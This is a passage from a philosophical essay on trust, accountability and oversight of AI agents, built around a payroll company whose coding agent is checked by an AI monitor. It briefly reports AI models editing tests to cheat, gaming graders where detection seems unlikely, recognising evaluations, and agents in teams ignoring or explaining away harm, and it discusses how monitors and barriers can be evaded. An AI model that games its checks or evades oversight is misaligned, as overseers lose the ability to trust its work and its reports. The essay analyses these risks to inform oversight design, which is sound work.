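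Nickel doubts that trust in engineers fully explains trust in automation, partly because users depend on the system's outputs and not on the engineers'. The explanation also applies equally well to buses and banisters, so it doesn't show why we should speak of trusting automated systems in particular. These are good reasons to doubt that trusting a system is just trusting its makers, but they don't count against holding the makers accountable when it fails.

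In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Pepijn Al argues that we should trust and blame the people who develop and use AI systems, because trust and blame can change what those people do. Trust signals dependence, and Karen Jones held that trustworthy people treat that as a reason to act. YouTube's recommendations, however, don't improve because a viewer trusts them, and blaming Google Maps for a wrong turn won't affect the next route it suggests. Al concludes that we only rely on such systems.

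A coding agent fits this argument less well than Google Maps does. The engineer can tell the agent that hundreds of people may miss their rent if the pay run fails, and it may then run more tests. The benefit of blaming it is less clear. The agent may apologise and fix the fault, but unless someone records the lesson or retrains the model, it will probably start its next task with no memory of the failure.

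Ordinary users also tend to look for a person to hold responsible, though they disagree about which one. In *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024), eight of 12 participants held developers responsible for ChatGPT's potentially deceptive outputs. Four thought users had some responsibility, and only one held ChatGPT alone responsible. But in *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who turn to AI for emotional support, many participants held users mainly responsible for bad outcomes, reasoning that users control the conversation and nobody forces them to take the advice. Most of these participants were imagining a generic user and might have judged their own case differently. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), nine of 15 researchers said that AI could not bear responsibility for core scholarly judgements, such as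 whether a claim is correct. These samples are small, and the counts don't show that people trust a system more when its developers are accountable.

There is a good argument that accountability should matter to trust. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) cites Winikoff's three prerequisites for people to trust an autonomous system: some social framework for recourse, a system that can explain its harmful decisions, and tests that give assurance about how it behaves. Developers can offer recourse by saying in advance what they will answer for. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) commends Google for promising to take on the legal risk of copyright claims against users of its Duet AI tool. The monitor's supplier could likewise promise to pay for certain kinds of leak that the monitor misses.

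### Old ropes and opaque models

Nguyen argues, against Goldberg, that trust in an object is often separate from trust in its maker. A climber may be sure that the manufacturer of an old rope was careful and meant well, but she still has to ask whether the rope will hold after everything that has happened to it. The same can be true of the payroll company's monitor. Its supplier can vouch for the version it tested, but not for how well that version works after the company raises the score needed for a flag or another developer updates the coding agent.

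The old rope example shows that judging a thing differs from judging its maker, but someone can still be accountable for the thing. If a climbing school gives a student an old rope and it snaps, the school is responsible, because it kept the rope and should have checked it. Similarly, the more the payroll company changes how it uses the monitor, the more responsible it is for what the monitor misses.

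Nguyen's other objection is that developers don't understand the inner workings of some machine learning systems. An expert can inspect a rope for damage, but nobody can inspect a large model as thoroughly.

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that opaque AI tools pose a serious problem for science. Members of a research team usually can't check all of each other's work, so they have to trust one another, and trust in this sense applies only to agents who can take responsibility. Scientists can use instruments they don't understand, provided that someone trustworthy does understand them and takes responsibility for them. Many AI tools don't meet this condition because they are too opaque for any expert ever to understand fully.

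Koskinen describes an experiment in which researchers designed a small, colourful patch that made image classifiers label almost any scene as a toaster. It isn't entirely clear why the patch worked. A scientist would notice that mistake but might miss a subtler one. Koskinen argues that nobody could take full, informed responsibility for the choices built into such a tool.

A scientist has to offer grounds that others can examine, and there may be none to offer when a claim comes from an opaque model. Perhaps the scientist and the tool could count as one extended agent, with the scientist answering for both, since people answer for their claims without understanding how their own memories work. Koskinen replies that scientists don't accept the hidden workings of a mind as a justification either.

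Koskinen's argument seems to set a demanding standard, requiring whoever answers for a tool to fully understand it. A drug company can answer for a medicine even if nobody knows exactly how it works, by showing what trials it ran, what warnings it gave and how quickly it reacted to reports of harm. The monitor's supplier could do much the same, but it might still be unable to tell the employees why the monitor missed the change that exposed their bank details. Whether that missing explanation leaves a gap in responsibility depends on what answering for something requires.

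### Answering for precautions

Philosophers speak of a *responsibility gap* when an autonomous system causes harm that nobody controlled or foresaw, so nobody seems responsible for it. In September 2026, Baum, Kiener and colleagues argued in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that the right kind of oversight closes this gap.

They illustrate the problem with the Secretary Agent, an AI agent that handles the correspondence of a woman who leads a research group. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies and accepts or declines meetings, dealing with dozens of items an hour. If she approved every action, she would lose the time she hoped to save, but if she only reviewed overall patterns occasionally, she would often notice harm too late. Each decision may also look reasonable by itself. Over a week, there is a good reason for every meeting the agent declines, but most of those meetings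 are with students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice.

Baum and colleagues conclude that much of the overseer's work has to happen before and after the agent acts. Beforehand she writes a *normative agenda*, which has four kinds of content. For the payroll agent it might include:

- *Purposes*: pay must be correct and on time, and correctness comes first.
- *Authorisation boundaries*: the agent may redesign reports but may not change who can see salaries.
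- *Considerations* for cases that the rules don't settle: a few pence matter to a part-time worker.
- *Escalation triggers*: the agent must stop and ask if a change would alter the pay of more than a hundred people.

Afterwards the research leader inspects what the agent did, including patterns over many actions, and revises the agenda. She might learn from the declined meetings that supervision matters more to her than she had written down. While the agent is working, the escalation triggers bring her back in at points she chose in advance. The payroll company's monitor works similarly when it sends a change to the engineer.

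If harm occurs anyway, the overseer has what Kiener calls *strict moral answerability*. She is answerable because the people affected, such as the neglected students, can demand her reasons. Her answerability is strict because she owes them a response even if she did nothing wrong, so it differs from blameworthiness. She may respond by justifying what happened, offering an excuse, showing that it fell outside her responsibilities, denying that the agent caused it or, if none of this is possible, apologising.

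The philosopher David Shoemaker has objected that people can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against causing it, which nobody has when the harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that someone who had no chance to prevent a harm at the time may still have had an earlier chance to take precautions against harms of that type.

The reply applies especially well to the payroll company. Even with the monitor that catches 90% of harmful changes, about two still go live every working week, roughly a hundred a year. The company can't tell in advance which harmful changes will get through, but it can easily work out that some will, so it can hardly say afterwards that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

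Baum and colleagues also distinguish four ways in which this kind of oversight can fail, and say who has to answer for each. At the payroll company they might look like this:

| Failure | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda doesn't mention who may see salaries | The company |
| Translation | The agenda mentions it, but the agent's software can't represent the rule properly | The supplier |
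| Compliance | The agent has the rule and breaks it | The supplier |
| Inspection | Nobody reads the record of what the agent did | The company, or the supplier if the record is unreadable |

Two parties can both be fully answerable for the same harm, since one party's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. Baum and colleagues therefore expect an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap, though they leave open who must pay compensation. They think current agents probably don't meet the conditions for this kind of oversight, which include having records that people can compare with the agenda and reliably adopting revisions. If so, they say, companies should postpone high-risk uses until agents meet those conditions.

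#### The illusion of control

An agenda, an inspection schedule and a file of revisions can make it look as though someone is in control when nobody is. Baum and colleagues call such empty routines "oversight theatre" and respond to this objection by arguing that their account makes them easier to recognise. On their account, a real agenda gives reasons and is more than a list for regulators, a real inspection looks for patterns across many actions, and the overseer remains answerable whether or not she completed the paperwork. They admit that none of this prevents the illusion.

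This is a modest reply, because someone still has to do the inspecting. One useful sign is whether inspections ever change anything. If the payroll company's agenda has stayed the same through a year of weekly reviews, either the company wrote an unusually good agenda or nobody is really reviewing the agent's work. Accountability is also a weak deterrent if the company only has to explain the harm, so it may need to expect to pay for the harm as well.

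### Whether one AI system can answer to another

Baum and colleagues leave aside cases with several interacting agents, but the payroll company already has two AI systems, and the monitor could ask the coding agent why a change touches the salary table. *Designing for Accountable Agents* quotes Virginia Dignum's definition of accountability as the need to explain and justify one's decisions to "partners, users and others with whom the system interacts". By this definition, one system can be accountable to another. But an agent that has learned to please its graders may offer whatever explanation the monitor is likely to accept. The monitor also did not suffer the harm, so any standing it has to demand an answer comes from the company.

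AI systems may be better at taking on a responsibility in advance than at answering for a failure afterwards. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model, across five of Anthropic's Claude models. Each team had eight coders and a project manager that divided up the work.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. No program could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to $1,445. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases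 that the program caught.

In the other task, the agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles. It was supposed to attract many views while keeping misinformation to at most 5%, but most of the popular articles were false. The safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

Teams usually did worse on safety than single agents. On the sepsis task, the team's average score was about 59 percentage points below the single agent's for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, and about 35 points below for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The gaps for the two least capable models were five points or less. On the news task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the others' gaps were 12 to 17 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from testing one agent alone.

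Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. The table gives their estimates of how many percentage points some of these added to the ordinary team's safety score across all five models, and includes the single agent for comparison.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
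| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was a coder whom the manager made responsible for the whole program's safety and who could change any file. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. Naming a lead helped a great deal on the sepsis task but not clearly on the news task, and the most reliable remedy was to use both a lead and a safety document. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety did not reliably help. Neither did adding reviewers, the arrangement closest to the payroll company's monitor, even when they were instructed to consider how the whole system would behave.

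Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from studies of bystanders who fail to help when others are present. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm or tried to fix it. Agents in teams were less likely to test the program, and when they noticed harm they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. On the sepsis task, differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage over the team and 76% of the safety lead's. On the news task, they accounted for only 16% of the single agent's advantage. The researchers didn't control these behaviours, so the percentages don't prove that the behaviours caused the differences in safety.

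These results complicate Al's claim that depending on an AI system doesn't affect what it does. Telling the lead agent that the others' work was its responsibility made it act more responsibly, at least on one task. But the lead could also change any file, and its instructions told it what to look after. Nobody held it to account when a program did badly. The results support giving AI systems responsibilities in advance, but they don't show that a system can answer for a failure.

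### Who answers for an unflagged change

The change that exposed the employees' bank details went live because the monitor didn't flag it, and the engineer never saw it. She can answer for the changes she read, and for whether she checked her weekly sample, but it would be unfair to blame her for a change the company had arranged for her not to read.

The monitor's supplier is accountable if it claimed the monitor could catch changes of this kind, or if it replaced the model without telling anyone. On Nickel's account of discretionary authority, developers take on obligations when they invite people to let a system settle a question. But the supplier may have promised only that the monitor catches 90% of harmful changes, and this change may have been among the remaining 10%. The coding agent's developer may likewise have been honest about how often the agent makes harmful changes. In that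 case both products worked as described, and the harm came from how the company combined them.

The company is then mainly answerable, because it decided to let unflagged changes go live without anyone reading them. Whether it also deserves blame depends on its precautions. It could defend itself by showing that it tested the monitor after every update, that it read random samples, and that reading every change would have cost more than the harm it prevented. It would have no such defence if its own tests had shown a catch rate of only 75%, because at that rate it should have paid people to read every change.

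Responsibility can also get lost inside the company. The engineer may assume that the monitor is handling dangerous changes, the security team that the engineer is, and the manager that the supplier is. The experiments with agent teams suggest making one person responsible for the unflagged changes, although the evidence comes from AI agents and is mixed even for them. That person would need time to read samples, and the authority to lower the score at which the monitor flags a change and to stop a release. If the company gave the engineer the job without that time or authority, the engineer would be blamed for failures they had little means to prevent.

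## Security-based trust: relying on constraints instead of character

If the payroll company makes one person responsible for unflagged changes, its clients will know whom to ask after a leak, but they would prefer that the company prevent it. The company could also configure its salary database to send nothing outside the company's network, whatever the agent writes and whatever the monitor misses. The engineer would then have a good reason not to worry about that kind of leak, one that doesn't depend on anyone's record, motives or promises.

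Computer security specialists, social psychologists and Schneier have all written about security-based trust, but they use the word "trust" so differently that a reader can easily misread one by assuming another's meaning.

### Three uses of the word

Computer security starts with a security policy, which *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* defines as a description of the user's security needs. The payroll company's policy might be that only payroll staff may see salaries. Security engineers call a component trusted if its failure can break the policy, and trustworthy if it won't fail. The monitor is trusted in this sense because salaries may leak if it fails. A payroll clerk who has secretly sold salary records for years is also trusted in this sense, because the policy depends on him keeping them private.

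In this sense, calling part of a system "trusted" is more a warning than a compliment. Security engineers list the trusted parts so that they can inspect them, and they try to keep the list short. To take the monitor off the list, the company has to change the system's design; becoming suspicious of the monitor isn't enough. Once the database blocks all transfers outside the network, a failure of the monitor can no longer cause that sort of leak, but the part of the database that blocks the transfers is now on the list.

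In social psychology, Toshio Yamagishi distinguished trust from assurance, which is the expectation that others will behave well because it is in their interest. According to *Commitment-enhancing tools in centipede games*, Toshio and Midori Yamagishi proposed in 1994 that assurance belongs to relationships with little uncertainty, in which people expect to keep dealing with each other, and that Japanese society relies heavily on it. General trust, by contrast, extends to people one may never meet again. Hardin's view is that I trust you when you want our relationship to continue, which is very like what Yamagishi calls assurance.

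In Yamagishi's stricter sense, people trust when they voluntarily expose themselves to greater gains and losses from what someone else does (Yamagishi, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2005, *Separating Trust from Cooperation in a Dynamic Relationship*). The paper's examples include asking a stranger in a theatre to watch your coat and lending a colleague money without a binding agreement or collateral. A lender who insists on both is less exposed, and so shows less trust.

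Schneier counts dependence on laws and security technologies as a kind of trust and calls it social trust. Someone who asks a friend to take a package across town has interpersonal trust in the friend, while someone who pays the post office to take it has social trust, meaning they find the service reliable and predictable. Food at a fast-food restaurant staffed by teenagers is almost certainly safe because the company's systems guide nearly everything the staff do.

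On Schneier's account, a customer who eats at a restaurant without worrying has social trust in it. Yamagishi would call this mostly assurance if the customer is counting on the staff's wish to keep their jobs. A security engineer would call the cook trusted because he could poison the food.

### Friends and services

Schneier thinks that we regularly mistake services for friends because we use the word "trust" for both. People already do this with companies, which encourage it with mascots and chatty social media accounts, and Schneier expects AI to make the mistake much easier. People tend to assume that things are the same inside as they appear on the surface. An AI system converses like a person, but its replies are shaped by training and instructions that the user can't see, and by a company that needs to make a profit.

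Suppose the coding agent finishes a task by writing that it checked the tax tables twice because payday matters to people. The engineer may feel that a colleague is looking out for the staff. If the agent then recommends a storage service, she can't tell from its friendly tone whether the agent's supplier earns a commission. She would learn more from the supplier's contract. Schneier calls services that secretly work for their owners "double agents".

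Schneier argues that governments should regulate AI companies rather than AI systems, because AIs have no agency and a person is always responsible for what they do. He allows that this may not be true forever. His warning against mistaking services for friends doesn't depend on that claim, since a system that really cared about the engineer might still have learned to favour its maker's products, just as a kind and honest salesman may believe too readily in what he sells.

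### Whether constraint supplies trust or replaces it

Some philosophers would say that a company that constrains its systems well enough has nothing left to trust them with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if we had a guarantee that people would pull through for us, we would not need to trust them. *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002) makes the same point about proofs. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007), a Nobel lecture in economics, gives an extreme case. Some tribes in Washington state used to punish a wrongdoer by leaving him without a boat on an island too far out to swim ashore. They could rely on him to stay there, but it would be absurd to say they trusted him to.

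Like the island, the database that sends nothing outside helps mainly by changing what the engineer stands to lose. Even the monitor that catches 90% of harmful changes isn't good enough to rely on if one harmful change in a hundred exposes every salary and does a thousand times the usual damage. If the database stops every such exposure, relying on the monitor makes sense again.

If an exposure would do no more damage than an ordinary harmful change, relying on the monitor is worthwhile as long as the barrier stops more than about 91% of exposures. The barrier doesn't improve the agent or the monitor, and the engineer learns nothing new about either.

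O'Neill replies to the guarantee view that guarantees are always incomplete, which is why people need trust. Someone also has to carry out the measures we take against betrayal. Diners who count on health codes, for example, depend on the inspectors who enforce them. *Can Centralized Sanctioning Promote Trust in Social Dilemmas?* formalizes this point with a game in which a central authority can impose sanctions, but the players are unsure what type of authority it is. When they are fully pessimistic about it, the authority has almost no effect on what they do. Constraints encourage people to depend on one another only if they have some faith in whoever applies the constraints.

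Constraints seem to move trust as well as replace it. The company no longer needs to trust the agent with the salary data, but it now depends on the engineers who configured the database and on anyone who can change the configuration. If the company thinks these people take their job seriously, its reliance on them may be trust in the full sense. It is harder to say that the company trusts the database itself, since most of the arguments against counting reliance on the monitor as trust also apply to the database.

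Companies can also limit their exposure without forcing anyone to behave well. Yamagishi and colleagues designed a game in which two people repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. At the start, each gains 10 points if both cooperate and loses 10 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 30 and the other loses 30. Before each later round, players can raise or lower all their own possible gains and losses by a tenth of their original size. A cautious player can cooperate at low stakes and raise them as her partner proves reliable. Across six studies, players cooperated more than in comparable ordinary games of this type, sometimes averaging about 95% cooperation. The researchers conclude that cooperation leads to trust, not the other way round.

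The payroll company might copy this by letting its agent work on report layouts for some months before it touches tax calculations. But in one version of the game, players didn't know how high their partners had set their stakes, so they couldn't wait until the stakes were high to defect. A coding agent can usually tell what it has access to, so its good behaviour on report layouts is weak evidence that it would behave well once it could change people's pay.

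### Barriers and penalties

The tribes relied on a barrier, while a lender who takes collateral relies on a penalty. Both are constraints, but a penalty works only on someone who minds it. Hurwicz's lecture helps show why this matters for AI.

Economists who design rules for markets and public services often look for rules under which no participant can gain by changing strategy while the others keep to theirs. Hurwicz denies that such rules enforce themselves, as some argue, because those who argue this consider only the strategies that the rules allow, and people can also cheat. He therefore distinguishes the legal game, which contains only permitted strategies, from the true game, which contains everything the players could do. On a strong definition, enforcement succeeds if every player has, for each illegal strategy, a legal one that is better for them. Hurwicz thinks this definition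 may be too strong, because even a normally law-abiding person may not find it worthwhile to keep the law when everyone else breaks it.

In the payroll company's legal game, the agent writes code and the tests show whether it works. The company might design the tests so well that, among permitted strategies, writing correct code always gives the best result. In the true game, the agent may also be able to edit the tests, as Redwood Research's cheating models did. The company could discourage an employee from doing this by threatening to dismiss him, but it has no comparable threat against the agent, which has no wages or career to lose. Training could make cheating less likely, but the supplier controls the training, and a model that has learned to get high scores from its grader may avoid cheating only where it predicts the grader will notice.

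The company does better to make the cheating impossible by keeping the tests where the agent can't write to them. Penalties still help, because the supplier minds losing money. So when people depend on an AI system under constraint, the system is constrained mainly by barriers, and the people behind it mainly by penalties. Assurance in Yamagishi's sense therefore fits the supplier much better than the agent.

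### Who checks the checks

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that a husband sets over his wife. Plato had been more hopeful, and in the *Republic* Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz points out that if every guard needs another, the regress is infinite and enforcement seems impossible, because the supply of guards is finite. Sharing guards doesn't solve the problem, because each can watch only so much.

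Software has a similar regress. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) argued that scrutinizing a program's source code is never enough to make it safe to use, because the user also depends on the other programs that prepare and run it. He suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. The payroll company can only partly follow this advice, because the agent wrote most of its recent software. For that software, the company would have to ask about the people who trained the agent, and they never saw the payroll code.

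Nobody can check everything, so the company has to decide where to stop checking. It has several options, and each leaves it relying on something different.

| Where checking stops | At the payroll company | What it still relies on |
|---|---|---|
| A simple component | The database refuses all connections from outside | The settings, and everyone able to change them |
| Independent checks | Two monitors from different developers, and the engineer's weekly sample | The checkers' mistakes not coinciding |
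| An outside audit | A security firm tries to get a leak past the monitor | The firm's skill and its independence |
| People who are liable | The supplier must pay for certain leaks | The courts, and the supplier having the money |

Simple components come closest to Hurwicz's examples of physical enforcement, such as spikes at a car park's exit that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves the wrong way. Hurwicz thinks physical enforcement is perhaps the least important way to end the regress, but its equivalent probably matters more in software. One person can read every line of a short access rule, but nobody can read a large model that way. However, a simple rule can forbid only what someone can state simply. The company can write a rule that no data leaves the network, but not one that all pay must be fair. Schneier similarly complains that social trust has to follow rules and ignore most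 of the context to work at scale. The database will also block the monthly report to the tax office until someone writes an exception, and each exception could leak data.

Hurwicz imagines a variant of independent checks in which three guards stand in a circle. The first watches the treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second, so every guard is watched without a fourth. At the payroll company, the monitor could check the agent's changes, the engineer could check a sample of the changes the monitor didn't flag, and the monitor could check the release records to see whether she had opened them. Hurwicz says the circle works if watching makes the guards honest. It wouldn't help if all the guards overlooked the same fault, which is a real possibility when two of them are AI systems, because language models share errors.

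O'Neill explains in *What makes a Good Auditor?* that audits have to give the people under audit a reason to perform well and give outsiders evidence about whom to trust. An audit can do one without the other. A security firm's two-hundred-page report may frighten the monitor's supplier into improving its product and still be useless to a small client who can't understand it. A simple grade would be easier to read, but someone has to decide how much each kind of leak should count towards it, and the client doesn't see that decision.

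O'Neill also warns that audits can distort the work they measure. When British hospitals had to shorten their waiting lists, they had a reason to prioritize the procedures that shortened them fastest, even if other patients had greater medical need. If the payroll company judged the monitor's supplier by how few false alarms the engineer had to read, the supplier could improve its results by raising the score needed for a flag, and more harmful changes would go live. O'Neill notes that reported public trust fell during the same decades in which governments and institutions expanded audit. This counts against the assumption that more auditing will by itself produce more trust, but it is weak evidence that audit damages trust, since much else changed over that period and, as O'Neill stresses elsewhere, what people tell pollsters about trust is a poor guide to whom they rely on.

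Liability appeals to the self-interest of people near the end of the chain. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs. Senior judicial officials set a trap and had the corrupt staff arrested. Hurwicz thinks the officials acted from self-interest, because the case helped their careers and protected them from blame. Voters can also end the regress, even if every official is selfish. They can remove a supervisor who ignores corruption, and they have a reason to do so because corruption harms them. Since the voters are protecting their own interests, nobody has to be added above them.

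The payroll company's clients are in a similar position, since they can take their business elsewhere and may be able to sue. They have the strongest incentive to catch the company's failures but are the least able to see them. A client can't punish the company for a leak that no one has noticed, or for pay that has been a few pence short for a year. Liability therefore depends on some other way to detect failures, such as the engineer's sample or an outside audit.

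Hurwicz doesn't think everyone is selfish. He uses the term *intervenors* for people who enforce rules because they believe in them and who have the standing to influence others. He thinks intervenors, such as good judges, may be rare but do exist. An intervenor ends the regress through character, much as Plato's guardians were meant to. O'Neill similarly holds that the question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer and that at some point we just have to trust.

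That conclusion doesn't quite follow for AI systems. Every chain of checks ends in something unchecked, but relying on something unchecked is not enough for trust, as the shoppers after the poisonings show. If the chain ends at the access rule, the company is only relying on a mechanism. If it ends at a security specialist who would resign before approving a release she thought unsafe, the company may be trusting her. The regress shows that an organisation needs more than verification, but not that the last thing in the chain must have goodwill.

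The company can still choose what to leave unchecked. It is better off choosing things whose failure people would quickly notice, and relying on several that are unlikely to fail together. A database rule and an honest specialist have little in common, so whatever makes one fail will probably not make the other fail.

### Evidence from design, organisation and outside

Someone who can't do this checking needs evidence from those who can. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) ask when an ordinary user's trust is justified. They work at Google, which develops such assistants. They hold that users depend on both the assistant and its developer, and that both must be competent and aligned with the user's values and interests. An assistant may be very good at booking holidays and still steer users toward hotels that pay its developer.

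Manzini and colleagues borrow the idea of confidence, or "assured reliance", from other philosophers for cases where people can form no view about motives. A patient may know nothing about a hospital's doctors but have confidence in the hospital because of professional standards and the law. They argue that when the other party may have competing interests, people should depend on such assurances and not on trust. They propose that evidence should come from three levels.

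The first is the design of the assistant. Developers should test it throughout development, study how people actually use it, and watch for misuse after release. For the payroll company's monitor, this would include testing whether engineers read too much into a lack of alerts. But developers can't foresee every way people will use a system, or how several systems will interact.

The organisation behind the assistant should therefore supply evidence about itself. It could publish the principles it follows and the risks it has tested for, and set up an internal team, separate from the builders, to look for faults. Manzini and colleagues favour claims precise enough that someone could show them to be false. An engineer can check a supplier's claim that its monitor catches 90% of a published set of faults, but not a claim such as "We take security seriously".

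But companies have commercial reasons to present themselves well, and sometimes good safety reasons to keep details secret. Manzini and colleagues add that a company may improve its reputation by making a commitment and suffer little for breaking it. The remaining level is outside governance, which includes regulators, standards bodies and independent auditors with the power to check what companies report and to give users redress. In 2026, for example, an outside review found gaps in one laboratory's monitoring of its own AI agents.

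Manzini and colleagues describe all this evidence as a signal of trustworthiness rather than full proof, because some uncertainty will remain with systems that act on their own. They think it reduces the need for trust, particularly in developers. The scheme is helpful, but it has the same regress, since a user who can't judge the monitor usually can't judge its auditor either. It also works better for claims about competence than for claims about alignment, because an auditor can rerun a fault test far more easily than it can establish whose interests an agent would serve in an untested situation.

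### Combining character with constraint

AI laboratories now publish documents that try to provide for both character and constraints. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models describes the character the company hopes they will have. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values and also to be an AI that people can rightly trust on the evidence available to them. It wants Claude to accept human oversight even when Claude has good reasons for an action that nobody else can verify, because the people overseeing it can't tell well-founded confidence from mistaken confidence.

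Suppose the payroll agent is certain, correctly, that a tax table is wrong, but may not change pay without approval. On this approach it would report the error and wait. Some staff might be underpaid for a day, but the engineer could rely on the agent's restraint without first finding out how good its judgement is. Anthropic is aiming for trust that is both justified and well-grounded.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, in October 2026. The spec is now founded on faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The revision gives models more discretion, which makes their character matter more, but it keeps the constraints.

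Both documents describe what a developer wants its models to be like, but they are not evidence that the models turned out that way. A *safety case* is meant to supply that evidence through a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already make such arguments for aircraft. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed several arguments that developers of advanced AI could use. A developer could argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that the controls around it would prevent one. If neither is true, it could argue that the system is trustworthy, meaning that it would behave well even though it could do great harm.

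For the payroll agent, the argument from control would be that no change it writes can expose the salary data, because the database won't send the data. A security firm can test this by trying to get the data out. The argument from trustworthiness would be that the agent wouldn't try to expose the data even if it could. This is hard to test because a capable model may recognise the test.

Developers therefore have good reason to argue from control while they can. But an agent that becomes better at its job may also become better at getting around barriers, so an argument from control needs fresh tests after every update, as does the evidence for the monitor. A barrier strict enough to contain a very capable agent might also stop it from doing the work the company bought it for. For example, barring an agent from changing the pay calculation keeps it from fixing errors there as well as from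 introducing them. If the company wants those corrections and can't read every one, it has to rely to some extent on the agent's character, whether or not it calls this trust.

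## How people who oversee AI actually rely on it

If the payroll company has to rely on its agent's character, it does so mainly through the engineer, who decides each day what to read and what to let through. Philosophers have mostly asked when such reliance is warranted and when it amounts to trust. Psychologists and computer scientists ask people how much they trust a system and then watch whether they follow it, and people's answers often don't match their behavior.

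### Judgements, attitudes and behaviour

*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several things that researchers have called "trust". *Perceived trustworthiness* is a judgement about a system, for instance that it is accurate or honest. *Attitudinal trust* is a willingness to rely on the system when the outcome is uncertain. *Trusting behaviour* is what the person then does, such as following a recommendation or handing over a task. People can show all of these towards an untrustworthy system, because they form impressions quickly and from few cues.

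In the model that Roger Mayer and colleagues developed for organisations, judging someone trustworthy leads to trusting them, and that trust leads to acting on it. Everett and colleagues report many exceptions. Some people say they trust a system but don't use it, perhaps because the technology makes them anxious. Others call a system untrustworthy and still change their minds because of its advice. People are also more inclined to trust AI when a task strains their attention, which is when an overseer would most need to check its work.

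Common measures blur these distinctions. One widely used questionnaire on trust in automation puts "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" on a single scale. Research on coding tools tends to look only at behaviour. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* reports that some articles co-written by employees of Microsoft, Google or Amazon treat a high rate of accepting generated code as trust. It objects that time pressure and the task also affect what developers accept, and that many developers use AI assistants whose accuracy they distrust. If accepting code meant trusting it, the engineer would completely trust the monitor on about 190 changes a day, however much she worried about them.

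### How researchers score reliance

Researchers who study AI advice increasingly score how close people come to appropriate reliance, the standard from which Ferrario's account of trust starts. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that did so. The older scores are simple fractions:

over-reliance = (wrong advice the person follows) / (all wrong advice)

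under-reliance = (correct advice the person rejects) / (all correct advice)

These fractions leave out what the person would have decided alone. Someone who makes the same mistake as the AI gets a worse score for over-reliance, even if the advice had no effect. In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed scores that use only the cases in which a person's initial answer differs from the advice:

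relative AI reliance = (wrong initial answers the person gives up for correct advice) / (all wrong initial answers that met correct advice)

relative self-reliance = (right initial answers the person keeps against wrong advice) / (all right initial answers that met wrong advice)

Suppose an engineer judges 100 changes as safe or harmful, then sees an AI monitor's verdict on each and may change her mind. If she always told good advice from bad, she would score 1 on both measures.

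| Her initial judgement | Monitor's verdict | Changes | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 80 | Keeps her judgement |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | Switches in 5 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | Keeps her judgement in 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Keeps her judgement |

Her agreement with the monitor on 94 changes doesn't show that her trust is well placed, even though the monitor is right 90% of the time. She accepts nine of its ten wrong answers, an over-reliance of 9 out of 10, but she would have made six of those mistakes without it. She switches to the monitor's answer in only 5 of the 10 cases where she is wrong at first and it is right (her relative AI reliance), and she keeps her own answer in only 1 of the 4 cases where she is right at first and it is wrong (her relative self-reliance). Her accuracy rises only from 84% to 86%, whereas copying the monitor every time would have given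 her 90%.

The self-reliance score is based on only four changes, which will be a common problem with good monitors. A better monitor makes fewer mistakes for the engineer to resist, so the company would need many hundreds of changes to measure whether she can resist them.

These scores also depend on how each decision turned out. If the engineer follows a well-tested monitor on a change she can't assess herself, and the monitor is wrong, she has over-relied on it by this measure, even though her reliance was warranted. Even a very sensible person would therefore fall short of this ideal of appropriate reliance.

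In 20 of the 22 experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the advice. The engineer gives no answer about an unflagged change. By the older fractions, she over-relies on the monitor every time it misses something, but that result reflects the company's arrangement and doesn't measure her judgement. To measure her judgement, the company could mix some unflagged changes with flagged ones and ask what she thinks of each one before showing her the monitor's verdict.

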